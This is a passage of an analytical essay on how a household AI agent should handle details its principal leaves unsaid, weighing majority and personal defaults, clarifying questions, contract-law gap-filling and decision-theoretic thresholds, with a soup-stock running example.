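Porat and Strahilevitz answer the worry that people change by pointing to research on personality. In one study they cite, people's traits at 33 correlated strongly with their traits at 42, at 0.85 on average for men and 0.78 for women. But specific preferences may be less durable than personality. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, each participant described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again at the next survey. Of the 470 planned experiences that took place and had complete ratings, 17.5% were followed by shifts of at least three points on a seven-point scale in two to five of the six preferences.

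That figure probably overstates how unstable preferences are in general, because participants picked preferences they thought the event might affect. Some ratings may also have shifted without any event. Still, large changes within two weeks were not rare, and an agent that had learned the old preferences would have had little warning.

Li and colleagues also tested whether language models notice such changes. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, during which life events altered some of the users' preferences. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct answers, but never says so. The models then had to pick the response that suited the user's current preference from five options. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong options reflected the old one. All 25 models chose this outdated option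 more often than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

The scores are low partly because the researchers discarded any question that at least one of five models could answer without the conversation history. Newer models may also do better. The bias towards old preferences is more informative, because it persisted even when users had expressed the new preference within the previous two weeks. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models tested by 11 to 22 points.

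So an agent needs to reconsider what it has learned as well as store it. According to DeMott, a human agent's duty is to interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes, and last year's choice of soup is only indirect evidence of those. A principal who mentions a new baby, a diagnosis or a vegetarian partner moving in gives the agent reason to doubt several stored defaults at once, even if the principal never mentions food.

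### Watching private life

To learn what a household takes for granted, an agent has to observe it. Porat and Strahilevitz say one advantage of their scheme is that systems can collect much of the data without any effort from the person. They compare this to a film service that monitors how often a viewer laughs or cries. Many people would find that comparison alarming. In a survey that Porat and Strahilevitz cite, only about 16% of Americans said companies could use their personal information in any way without violating their privacy. The two also acknowledge that strict data protection, as in the European Union, could prevent personalised defaults from developing.

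Some of the conflict is avoidable, because the agent can keep the default and discard the observations behind it. To make the soup, it needs to know "no meat stock", not who ate what on which day. It could also learn only from what the principal tells it and from corrections, which would be slower but involve no watching. And it could let the principal inspect and change its entries, as Porat and Strahilevitz propose for consumer profiles. But even an entry as short as "no pork" can be sensitive.

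People also differ on what the agent may record. *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (2023) represents a user's attitude to each privacy option, such as sharing data if the user is notified, as a number from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval). The user's agent has some of these numbers and must fill in the others, for example by asking. Asking makes particular sense here because some people object to being watched, and an agent that watched them to find this out would already have done what they object to.

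Guests and other household members are a further complication. A principal can agree to let the agent learn their habits, but a visiting friend who leaves the bacon on the side of the plate hasn't agreed to let it learn theirs. If the agent keeps no record of guests, it can't learn the friend's diet over repeated visits.

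## The case for leaving the omission open

Suppose a couple has argued for months about whether to stop eating meat. They ask an agent to make soup and don't mention the stock because they haven't agreed on it, not because they take it for granted. An agent that follows the majority would use beef stock because most people in their country accept it. An agent that follows its principals' habits would also use beef stock because the household has done so for years. Either agent would be taking a side in an argument that was the couple's to settle.

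When a vegetarian forgets to say which stock to use, there is a right answer that the agent doesn't know, so more evidence about that person would help. Neither member of the couple has made a decision for the agent to discover, so studying their past soups would only make it more confident in its guess.

The case for leaving an omission open applies only to features that the principal would want to decide, or would be upset to find that someone else had decided. People delegate chores so that they don't have to think about them, and a principal who had to approve each pinch of pepper might save little effort by delegating the cooking.

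### Penalty defaults

Some contract scholars favour penalty defaults, which are deliberately unwelcome rules meant to get people to fill gaps themselves. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner set out the idea in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). American courts supply a reasonable price if a sales contract omits one, but they generally refuse to enforce a contract that omits the quantity, which amounts to setting the quantity at zero. Since the parties don't want that, the rule gives them a reason to write down a number, which they can do far more easily than a court can work one out later.

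Ayres and Gertner's other main example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A mill owner sent a broken crankshaft away by carrier, the carrier was late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect them. Some invented figures show why that rule leads people to disclose information. Of 100 shippers, 90 lose £10 if a parcel is late and 10 lose £200. With ordinary care, one parcel in ten arrives late. Special care costs the carrier £5 a parcel and cuts the risk to one in fifty.

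- If the carrier must compensate every loss in full, it expects to pay £2.90 a parcel on average and adds that to everyone's fare. A shipper with £200 at stake gets cover worth £20 for £2.90. If he declared the risk, the carrier would charge him £9, made up of £5 for special care and £4 for the remaining risk. He keeps quiet, and his parcel travels with ordinary care.
- If the carrier owes only the ordinary £10 unless told otherwise, it adds £1 to the fare. The same shipper now bears an expected £19 of his own loss, so silence costs him £20. He declares the risk, pays £9, and his parcel gets special care.

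The second rule saves £11 on each of the ten valuable parcels. (Under the first rule the other 90 shippers could each save £1.90 by declaring that they had little to lose, but haggling over the fare would probably cost them more than that.)

The incentive is less dependable than these figures suggest. In *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, Barry Adler objects that the standard model treats the damages from a breach as certain, when they depend on chance. He argues that when damages are uncertain, a party may have reason to conceal what it knows even with the penalty in place.

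A household agent could copy the device by announcing that it makes soup with plain water unless someone names a stock, which would prompt anyone who cares about the soup to name one. But the shipper kept quiet because speaking would raise his fare, whereas a principal gains nothing by withholding the information. Most principals who omit the stock have simply not thought of it, and a penalty works only on people who know about it in advance. The agent would often serve thin soup to someone who never learned why, and deliberately serving its principal badly is hard to reconcile with a duty of loyalty. The rule about missing quantities is easier to borrow, because the agent would add no stock until someone said which, and the principal would lose only time.

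Research on pensions supports a mild version of this pressure. People put off changing a default, and *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues) finds that a default savings rate far from what someone wants can leave that person better off, because it prompts them to opt out sooner. Employers can also do without a default. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied new employees who had to say whether they wanted to join a retirement savings plan. It found that this requirement raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points, compared with leaving people out until they signed up. In the paper's model, compulsory choice works best when people are prone to procrastinate and differ widely in what they want, while financial illiteracy favours automatic enrolment. Common sense also differs widely between people, at least in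 a mixed population. But the point about illiteracy is a warning to any agent that relies on questions, since forcing a choice does little for someone who doesn't know enough to make it.

### Two ships called Peerless

In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (Court of Exchequer, 1864), a contract's wording fitted two ships equally well. The buyers had agreed to take 125 bales of Surat cotton "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay". They said they meant the Peerless that sailed in October. The seller offered them cotton from another Peerless, which sailed in December, and sued when they refused it.

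The seller's lawyer argued that the ship didn't matter, because the words only meant that the contract would end if the vessel sank. Chief Baron Pollock, one of the three judges, compared the contract to an order for wine from a particular estate when two estates have the same name. The buyers' lawyer then argued that there was no *consensus ad idem* (agreement on the same thing), and so no binding contract, because each side meant a different ship. The judges stopped him there and ruled for the buyers without giving reasons. A modern summary, *Raffles v Wichelhaus and Another*, presents the lawyer's phrase as part of the holding and attributes the result to identical words of offer and acceptance that could objectively refer to different ships.

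The court left both meanings open, though it could have asked which Peerless most cotton merchants would have had in mind. An agent faces a similar ambiguity when its principal asks for "the soup we had at the weekend" after lentil soup on Saturday and chicken soup on Sunday. The more popular soup would be a poor guide to which one the principal meant.

The parallel is limited because the judges could leave the cotton with the seller, while a household still wants dinner. The principal also had a particular soup in mind and is probably in the next room. For an agent, the case is a reason to stop and check before choosing between two reasonable meanings, but no reason to abandon the soup.

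### Preferences that people have yet to form

Checking is only useful if the principal has an answer. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that people often don't. Designers of agents tend to assume a user who knows what they want and merely hasn't said it. Saracay and colleagues hold that people construct many preferences during a conversation, as they learn what there is to prefer. They borrow three categories from the economics of information:

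- People can state a preference about a search feature as soon as someone asks. Whether a vegetarian will eat beef stock is a search feature.
- An experience feature needs examples. Someone may not know how thick they like lentil soup until they see two bowls of it.
- A credence feature needs an explanation. A person who has just moved from Paris to Chicago may say that eggs belong on the counter, without knowing why Americans refrigerate theirs.

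To test the idea, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, they could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for a technical explanation. Nobody stated a preference for all ten straight away. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after getting an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone.

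The sample was small, and offering help with each question may have encouraged people to ask for it. The researchers also counted any written preference as a success, so the percentages don't show that the preferences were firm or that the owner would have liked the sweater. The study does show that many people will decline to answer a direct question about an ordinary purchase if they have the option.

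The researchers then built a shopping test with 100 simulated customers for each of three catalogues: clothes, films and books. An agent had up to five turns of conversation, searched the catalogue and recommended five items, from which the customer chose one. The agent succeeded if the customer chose the target, an item that a real person had bought or rated highly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time on average when it was given every preference at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to draw the preferences out. None of the five models exceeded 56% on any catalogue when they had to draw the preferences out.

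Part of that drop follows from the design. The simulated customers could not form a preference about an experience feature without an example, or about a credence feature without an explanation, so an agent that only asked questions was bound to fail. The agents' own choices are more informative. Their instructions summarised the three categories, yet in the typical conversation every model asked between six and ten questions and gave no explanations. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's own descriptions of the items with complete ones raised its success rate from 36% to 46%. Newer models may explain more readily.

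The test also fixed each customer's target in advance, so it measured how well an agent could uncover a hidden answer. That is closer to the case of the forgetful vegetarian than to that of the undecided couple. Because the couple haven't decided, the agent's examples can influence their choice. If it describes three soups and all of them contain meat, it has influenced the decision, just as it would have by opening the carton. An agent that wants to leave the choice with its principal has to offer options that differ on the point at issue, and perhaps mention that there are others.

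### Ways of leaving a matter open

Declining to assume doesn't have to mean asking a question and waiting. The agent in the kitchen could do any of the following:

- Ask whether beef stock is all right. This takes a few seconds if the principal is at home, and holds up dinner if not.
- Do only the part that it can undo. It can chop the vegetables and start them in water, since stock can go in later but can't come out again.
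- Offer alternatives, such as a lentil soup with vegetable stock and a barley soup with beef stock. This suits someone who hasn't decided, though it takes longer to read and answer than a yes-or-no question.
- State its assumption, by saying that it will use beef stock unless someone objects.
- Stop, leave the soup unmade and say why. This makes sense if the principal is out of reach and might never forgive the mistake.

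Stating an assumption keeps the matter open only if the principal hears it in time to object. An agent that messages someone in a meeting and pours the stock a minute later has filled the gap with a default and told them about it. Waiting for a reply would make the message a question. When the principal is standing in the kitchen and could easily object, stating an assumption takes less effort than asking a question and protects almost as well against a wrong guess.

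It isn't always clear which act the agent can undo. Even doing nothing can be unsafe, since eggs from a refrigerated shelf should not sit on the counter for an afternoon while the agent waits for an answer. The agent can store the eggs as the shop did, refrigerated or not, and move them later if needed. This keeps both places available, which is the purpose of waiting.

These methods also combine well. An agent that asks about the stock when it starts chopping may have its answer before the water boils.

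### What silence permits

Suppose that while unpacking, the agent finds a prescription in one of the bags, and a visitor asks what the medicine is for. Nobody has told the agent whether it may say, so it needs a rule for acts that nobody has mentioned. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) formalise two such rules in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*. Permissive closure lets an agent do anything the person has not forbidden, while prohibitive closure lets it do only what the person has permitted. They think permissive closure is reasonable for simple acts such as walking or sitting, and prohibitive closure for sensitive ones such as sharing personal information. On that view, the agent should not tell the visitor.

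People revise their wishes one statement at a time, so Olson and colleagues also work out how later statements change earlier ones. Under prohibitive closure, an act is permissible when the person has stated a permission that covers it and no prohibition defeats that permission. Their main illustrations concern a woman called Karli and her medical records, but the rules carry over to food:

1. A later permission makes an exception to a broader prohibition. After "don't cook with meat", the statement "you can use chicken stock" allows chicken stock and no other meat.
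2. A later prohibition cancels any permission that it fully covers. If the principal then says "don't cook with meat" again, chicken stock is off limits too.
3. A prohibition narrower than the permission applies whichever came first. "Use anything in the fridge" and "don't use the bacon" leave the bacon alone in either order.
4. Where a permission and a prohibition only partly overlap, the prohibition governs the overlap, again in either order.

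The second rule may misread people. Someone who repeats "don't cook with meat" in April may have forgotten that they allowed chicken stock in March, and may still be happy with it. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that a person may accept an exception they never stated. Under prohibitive closure, the resulting errors tend towards caution.

Their dialogue agent, SocialBot, applies these rules to people's tastes in food, drink and academic subjects. If it can't prove that Karli would allow it to reveal what she likes, it replies that it can't say. It answered all 1,536 test dialogues correctly. The researchers generated the dialogues to cover each kind of conflict and supplied the correct answers, so the result shows that the program follows its rules, but not whether people would agree with them. The system also handles only one person's wishes at a time, so it can't handle the couple who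 disagree about meat.

Prohibitive closure would not keep beef stock out of the vegetarian's soup. In this formalism, a permission covers every more specific way of doing what it permits. Beef soup is a soup, so "make soup" permits it unless the principal has forbidden meat. The choice between the two closures matters for acts outside the instruction, such as discussing the prescription or ordering more carrots on the principal's account. For details of how to carry out the instruction, the agent needs some other reason to hesitate, such as knowing that many people don't eat meat.

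### The irritation of being asked

People dislike having to explain what they think is obvious. Garfinkel (1967), in *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, had his students start ordinary conversations with friends and acquaintances and insist that they clarify commonplace remarks, while acting as if nothing about this was unusual. Twenty-three students reported 25 encounters.

A woman told a student in her car pool that she had had a flat tire. When the student asked what she meant, she looked stunned and replied with hostility that "a flat tire is a flat tire". When a husband said he was tired, his wife asked whether he meant physically, mentally or just bored, and then whether his muscles or his bones ached. She later questioned a remark he made about old films, and he told her to drop dead. Another student answered "How are you?" by asking whether the speaker meant his health, his money, his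 school work or his peace of mind. The speaker went red and said that he didn't care how the student was.

Garfinkel took the anger as evidence of a rule that people enforce on each other. A speaker is entitled to be vague and still expect to be understood, and a listener who withholds that understanding breaks the rule. An agent that asks about every omission would break it several times a day. It might also insult its principal, because asking whether the eggs go in the fridge, in a house where they always have, suggests that the agent has paid no attention.

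These were the students' own reports, and Garfinkel chose typical excerpts without counting how many people took offence. The people questioned were also talking to friends and spouses, whom they could expect to understand a great deal. They might forgive more in a machine, at least at first. But a single question was enough to anger the woman with the flat tire, so persistent questioning was not the only cause of the trouble.

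People ask each other to clear things up all the time, so questions in general can't be the problem. Linguists call this repair, and Albert and De Ruiter describe it as the way people detect and deal with trouble in speaking, hearing and understanding. The students had no such trouble. They knew what a flat tire was, and nothing they did next depended on whether it was the husband's muscles or his bones that ached. People also say "What do you mean?" to challenge a remark they find foolish, so the wording alone may have offended.

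The question "Is beef stock all right, or shall I use vegetable?" differs on each count. The agent doesn't know the answer, will act on it straight away, and has shown by naming two stocks that it understood the request. Agents don't reliably ask questions like this. In Saracay and colleagues' test, one in five of GPT-5.2's questions asked customers to confirm a preference they had already stated clearly. For example, it asked a customer who wanted an ensemble film with a strong female lead how strict each requirement was.

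An agent can also reduce the number of questions. Garfinkel noticed that people often let a vague remark pass and wait for the next one to make it clear, and an agent can do the same while it is still chopping carrots. One broad question can also replace many narrow ones. "Is there anything you don't eat?" covers both the stock tonight and the gelatine in next week's dessert, and few people would find it strange from someone who is about to cook for them. The agent can then limit further questions to those whose answers would change what it does enough to justify the interruption, which on most evenings would rule out asking about the tins.

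## How agreement, stakes and the cost of asking decide between them

An agent can estimate whether a question justifies the interruption before it asks. Let p be the chance that its best guess is right, L the loss to the principal if the guess is wrong, and c the cost to the principal of reading and answering a question. The guess is wrong with probability 1 − p, so guessing costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c, provided that the principal gives a true answer. Asking is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)L is greater than c, which is the same as

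p < 1 − c/L.

If making a mistake is no worse than asking a question, the agent should never ask. If making a mistake is a hundred times as bad, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99% sure.

The first two positions differ on where p should come from. An agent that follows the population default takes p from the share of people who hold that default, while an agent that learns personal defaults takes it from what this household has said and done. The third position applies when p is too low for the stakes, whichever source it came from. The kitchen numbers below are illustrative and use arbitrary units, in which the burden of answering a question is usually 1.

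### Guessing where the tins go

Suppose 80% of households keep their tins in the cupboard nearest the cooker (p = 0.8), a wrong guess costs the principal 4 in searching and moving tins (L = 4), and asking costs 1 (c = 1). Guessing costs 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average, which is less than the cost of asking. The agent's confidence of 0.8 is slightly above the threshold of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

This changes if the agent repeats its mistake. If it uses the same cupboard every week and nobody corrects it, the expected loss after n weeks is 0.8n, while the loss from asking once and remembering the answer is still 1. Asking has the lower total loss from the second week, and by the tenth week the loss is 1 with asking and 8 without. An agent that expected ten uncorrected deliveries would have to be 97.5% sure of the cupboard before skipping the question.

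Repetition matters much less if the agent learns from the first correction. The principal then loses 4 only once from a wrong guess, plus k for the effort of correcting it. Only one household in five has to make a correction, so the average loss from guessing is 0.2(4 + k). Every household would lose 1 by answering a question, so guessing is better as long as correcting the agent is less trouble than answering it. A principal who lets the first mistake pass and objects to the second has already lost 8, which raises the average loss from guessing to at least 1.6, so the agent should have asked.

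Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that compares asking a question with acting and being corrected, by simulating what would follow from each. They tested it with simulated users on factual questions that had several possible meanings. With a small language model, REVOIR gave its best answers after an average of 5.6 questions when its first answer ended the conversation. When users could correct it, it did about as well with two to four questions and corrections combined. None of the other methods in that comparison reduced the total.

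Wrong answers on a screen and tins in the wrong cupboard are easy to correct, but a mistake in a soup is not once someone has eaten it.

### When one mistake is much worse than the other

Suppose 20% of people avoid meat and would suffer a loss of 50 if the agent used beef stock. The other 80% like beef stock and would suffer a loss of 2 if the agent left it out.

| What the agent does | Loss if the principal avoids meat (20%) | Loss if the principal eats meat (80%) | Average loss |
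|---|---|---|---|
| Uses beef stock | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Leaves it out | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Asks first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The majority's choice is the worst of the three, even though the majority is as large as it was for the tins. When the losses are unequal, the most likely guess may not be the best. The asking rule still works if the agent applies it to each option separately and asks only when every guess has a higher expected loss than asking. If nobody is there to answer, it should leave the stock out.

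On these figures, using beef stock is better than leaving it out only if fewer than 2 in 52 people, or about 4%, avoid meat. If the agent can ask, it should use the stock without asking when fewer than 2% avoid meat, ask when between 2% and 50% do, and leave the stock out without asking when more than 50% do.

This division into acting, asking and holding back goes back at least to Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low it did nothing, if it was high it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, and in between it asked. To find the boundaries, Horvitz assigned a utility to acting and to not acting, both when the user wanted the service and when the user did not. If the program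 can't ask, there is a single boundary:

p* = h / (h + b),

where h is how much worse it is to act than to do nothing when the user doesn't want the service, and b is how much better it is to act when the user does. For the stock, h = 50 and b = 2, so the agent needs to be about 96% sure that the principal eats meat. Asking usually turns out better than an unwanted action and worse than a wanted one, so adding it as an option replaces the single boundary with two.

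The boundaries depend on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar window is a greater nuisance to someone concentrating on another task, so the program should be surer before it opens one. If the principal is in a meeting and the cost of asking rises to 2, asking about the stock is no longer worthwhile, and the agent should leave it out because the average loss from doing so is 1.6.

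One of Horvitz's twelve principles is to use dialogue to resolve key uncertainties, while considering how much a needless question would bother the user. Another is to prefer doing less but doing it correctly, as an agent would by making the soup without stock. LookOut also let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. A household agent could do the same, so that a vegetarian could raise the threshold for meat once instead of relying on anyone else's estimate of how much it matters.

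### What an answer is worth

The general formula covers any number of outcomes, and answers that settle only part of the matter. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, apply it to omitted details, drawing on Horvitz and on earlier decision theory. Let U(y) be the utility to the principal of an outcome y, h what the agent knows so far, q a question and o the answer. The value of asking is

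V(q | h) = E_o [ max_y E[U(y) | h, q, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h].

The first term is the best the agent could do after each possible answer, averaged over the answers. The second is the best it can do now. The agent should ask if the difference is greater than c.

Without asking about the stock, the agent does best to leave it out, which has an expected utility of −1.6. With an answer, it can always make the right soup, which has a utility of 0. The answer therefore adds 1.6 to expected utility and asking subtracts 1, for a net gain of 0.6. For the tins, the answer adds only 0.8 on a single delivery, so asking would result in a net loss of 0.2.

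A question is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. If the only stock in the house is vegetable, asking about beef won't improve tonight's soup. Garfinkel's students likewise had no use for the answers they demanded. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, before subtracting the cost of asking, a question never has negative expected value, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Their proof assumes that the agent revises its beliefs correctly and that asking changes only what the agent knows, which isn't true if the question offends the principal.

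The value of an answer also differs from the amount of uncertainty it removes. Pranav and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. Similarly, an agent may have no idea which of six hooks the empty shopping bags go on but be 80% sure about the stock. Asking about the hooks would remove more uncertainty, but hardly anyone would mind a wrong guess about them.

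An agent shouldn't require the same level of confidence before acting on every task. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models identify an animal from 100 candidates, for a reward of 1, and a disease from 15, for a reward of 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both tasks. An agent that calculated the value of each question kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. The best fixed threshold also depended on the size of the penalty. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 90% when the penalty was 0.01 per question and 50% when it was 0.10.

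The calculating agent did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for the best rival, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. The comparison favoured the rivals, because Dong and colleagues picked the best of several settings for them at each penalty. Even so, an agent that overestimates what it will learn from asking will ask too much, and the formula can't correct for that.

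Errors in p do little harm near the threshold, where asking and guessing lead to about the same average loss. If the agent believes that 20% of households keep their tins elsewhere when 30% do, it guesses and loses an average of 1.2, only 0.2 more than it would by asking. But if it believes that 1% of people avoid meat when 20% do, it uses beef stock without asking and loses an average of 10 instead of 1. Dong and colleagues found the models' stated probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals, so an agent's estimates may be least reliable where mistakes do the most harm.

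### Moving from the majority to the household

An agent that starts from the majority convention needs a rule for how quickly to abandon it. Suppose it has observed this household n times, and that the household followed the majority practice on k of those occasions. A standard estimate of the chance that it will do so next time is

(s·m + k) / (s + n),

where m is the share of the population's behaviour that follows the practice and s is the weight given to that share. The weight works like a number of imaginary earlier observations. Setting s = 10 and m = 0.8 is equivalent to having already seen ten deliveries in this house, with the tins in the usual cupboard after eight of them.

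With m = 0.8, the estimate falls as follows when every observation goes against the majority:

| Contrary observations | Estimate if s = 1 | Estimate if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

After two contrary observations, an agent using s = 1 would infer that the household probably keeps its tins elsewhere, while an agent using s = 10 would still choose the usual cupboard.

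The weight s should be small when homes differ from one another but are each consistent, and large when homes are alike but each varies from week to week. For example, in each of two towns, 80% of tins might end up in the usual cupboard. In the first town, 80 homes in 100 always use it and 20 never do, so the agent can learn a home's habit from a single look, and s should be close to zero. In the second, every home uses it about four weeks in five, so two contrary weeks are probably chance, and s should be large. In the usual statistical model behind the formula, the variance between homes is m(1 − m)/(s + 1), so researchers can estimate s by observing many homes several times each. If they ask each household only once, they can estimate m but not s.

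The estimate and the asking threshold together show when questions are most useful. Suppose only two cupboards are plausible. With c = 1 and L = 4, the agent should guess when one of them has a probability above 0.75. On the first day it guesses the usual one. After one contrary observation, neither cupboard reaches 0.75 whether s = 1 or s = 10, so the agent should ask, even though it now has more information. After three, an agent using s = 1 is 80% sure of the other cupboard and can use it without asking. With s = 10, neither cupboard reaches the threshold, so the agent should still ask. If nobody answers, it will choose the usual cupboard until the seventh contrary observation.

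When the stakes are higher, the agent needs to have observed more of the principal's choices before it acts without asking. With s = 1, an agent that has watched the principal eat five meals containing meat estimates a 97% chance that beef stock is acceptable. That would be more than enough for the tins, but using the stock without asking requires 98%. The estimate passes 98% after the tenth such meal.

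The formula gives a glimpse of a cupboard the same weight as a spoken instruction, whereas the legal ordering puts words above conduct. An agent can correct for this by counting an explicit statement as many observations. It should also give less weight to old observations, since habits change. Finding the tins where the agent itself put them should count for nothing unless the principal has clearly accepted the arrangement.

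### What the calculation leaves out

In the stock example, the loss of 50 is a vegetarian's and the loss of 2 is a meat eater's. Even an agent with one principal has to compare the two, because it doesn't know which kind of person its principal is. To average them, someone has to judge that the vegetarian's loss is 25 times the meat eater's, and how one person's distress compares with another's disappointment can't be measured. But the agent can choose without an exact ratio, because if a fifth of people avoid meat, leaving out the stock is better as long as the vegetarian's loss is more than four times the meat eater's. In a household with both kinds of person, the agent also has to decide whose loss counts when it can't please everyone.

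Some people would reject the comparison altogether. Someone who avoids meat for religious reasons may not accept that enough pleasant soups for other people could justify a small risk of breaking the rule. An agent could respect this by setting a limit on the chance of using meat by mistake, instead of weighing that chance against the benefits.

Averages also leave out attitudes to risk. A principal may prefer a dull soup every week to an excellent one that occasionally goes badly wrong. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures of what information is worth to someone who cares about risk: the increase in expected utility, and the most they should pay for it. When risk attitude is important, the paper advises against using the increase in expected utility to compare information across decisions. An agent that can ask only one question before the principal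 leaves for work makes this kind of comparison when it chooses what to ask.

The burden a question places on the user is rarely constant. Dong and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome and acknowledge that this simplifies how people experience effort. The tenth question of an evening probably annoys a user more than the first. Length matters too. In a study by Pranav and colleagues, participants answered fewer questions from a trained assistant but had more to read and write for each one.

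Answers aren't always reliable, either. Suppose that one in ten people who avoid meat says "fine" to beef stock without listening. That adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 1 to the average cost of asking, raising it to 2 and making it better to leave the stock out. The couple who haven't decided whether to eat meat have no settled answer to give, so there is no fixed utility to put in the formula. The formula also leaves out the value of making the decision oneself, or of being spared it. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that preferences evolve and that users want assistants to make some decisions for them. They add that their measure doesn't show how much each recovered detail matters to the user.

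Finally, a system that estimates a question's value only from its effect on tonight's soup will undervalue a broad question about diet, whose answer will also help with later meals. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe REVOIR as myopic because it looks only one step ahead, and say that it needs efficient ways to look further.

### What remains to be measured

Researchers can replace some of the invented numbers with evidence. Four empirical questions matter most for choosing between the positions:

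1. How far do people share defaults? This sets m, and so how often an agent will be right on its first day.
2. Does knowing the principal's country, religion or other group improve the estimate? If it does, the agent can start from the group's share in place of the whole population's.
3. How fast can an agent learn a home? The answer depends on how consistent each household is, how much households differ, and how well the agent uses what it has seen.
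4. Do agents know when to ask? An agent that never notices that the instruction leaves the stock open has no reason to compare the cost of a question with the cost of a mistake.

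## How widely everyday assumptions are shared

An agent that starts from the majority convention needs to know how large the majority is. It also needs to know whether people in the minority realise they are, because someone who knows their habit is unusual has a reason to mention it. The best evidence on both points comes from surveys about general claims and experiments with insurance policies.

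### Agreement and awareness

Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A Framework for Quantifying Individual and Collective Common Sense*, tried to measure how widely common sense is shared. According to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, a summary from their laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, the question had gone unanswered for lack of evidence. Whiting and Watts gathered 4,407 short claims in English. Some came from news stories, campaign emails and books of aphorisms, some from two collections of everyday knowledge used in AI research, and the rest from people recruited online. Then 2,046 American residents each rated 50 randomly chosen claims, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Each claim received about 23 ratings.

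Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, use the same ratings and score each claim as follows:

1. Let d be the share of raters who agree with the claim. The consensus score is c = 2|d − 0.5|, which is 0 when opinion divides equally and 1 when everyone gives the same answer.
2. The awareness score, a, is the share of raters who correctly predict which answer the majority gives.
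3. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, √(c × a).

For example, 19 of 22 raters agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 of the 22 thought most others would agree. Consensus is therefore 0.73, awareness is 0.95, and the claim scores 0.83. Each person also gets a score, which combines how often they agree with the majority and how often they correctly predict the majority's answer.

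Counting awareness fits Clark's account of common ground, but an agent should consider agreement and awareness separately, because different combinations can produce the same score. If 80% of people hold a default and everyone knows that most people do, the score is 0.77. It is also 0.77 if 95% hold the default but only two-thirds of people know that it is the usual one. The agent's guess is safer with the 95% majority, but people who differ are more likely to say so when everyone knows what most people assume.

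Facts, such as "The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church", scored on average 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than opinions, such as "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love". Claims about the physical world scored higher than claims about social life, and plain statements scored higher than figures of speech. Household defaults probably include both higher-scoring and lower-scoring kinds of claim. An agent can safely assume that its principal knows eggs break when dropped, but where eggs belong is partly a social convention.

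Each claim's score is uncertain. When Nguyen and colleagues randomly split the raters in half and scored the claims separately in each half, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60. Each half had about a dozen ratings per claim, so some of the difference must be due to chance.

Whiting and Watts also found that people who were better at reading others' emotions scored higher, while age and gender made no difference. That result is about how often people side with the majority, so older and younger people could still disagree with it on different claims.

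### What a whole group shares

Even when most people accept each claim in a set, hardly anyone may accept all of them. Whiting and Watts study this with a network that links people to the claims they accept. They look for a fraction p of the people who all share a fraction q of the claims. The more people they require, the fewer claims those people all share.

The set of assumptions that everyone shares can shrink quickly as more households are included. Suppose five households have the same five defaults to settle, and each departs from the majority on a different one. Every default then has an 80% majority, but any two households agree on only three defaults, any three on two, any four on one, and all five on none. An agent that always followed the majority would be right 80% of the time but make one mistake in every home.

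Using people's ratings of claims, Whiting and Watts found that collective common sense was rare, with at most a small fraction of people agreeing on more than a small fraction of the claims. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own". Food habits may vary less because many of them go together. For example, someone who avoids meat probably avoids gelatine as well.

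### Asking a language model instead

Surveying people about every assumption would be slow, so a developer might ask a language model what most people think. Nguyen and colleagues gave 35 models the same claims and two questions they had given human raters. They first scored each model as if it were another human rater. The average score was 71.9%, and 25 models ranked below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and outranked 64.5% of the human raters. Within model families, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 8.6 points. But models that users preferred in side-by-side comparisons did not score significantly higher.

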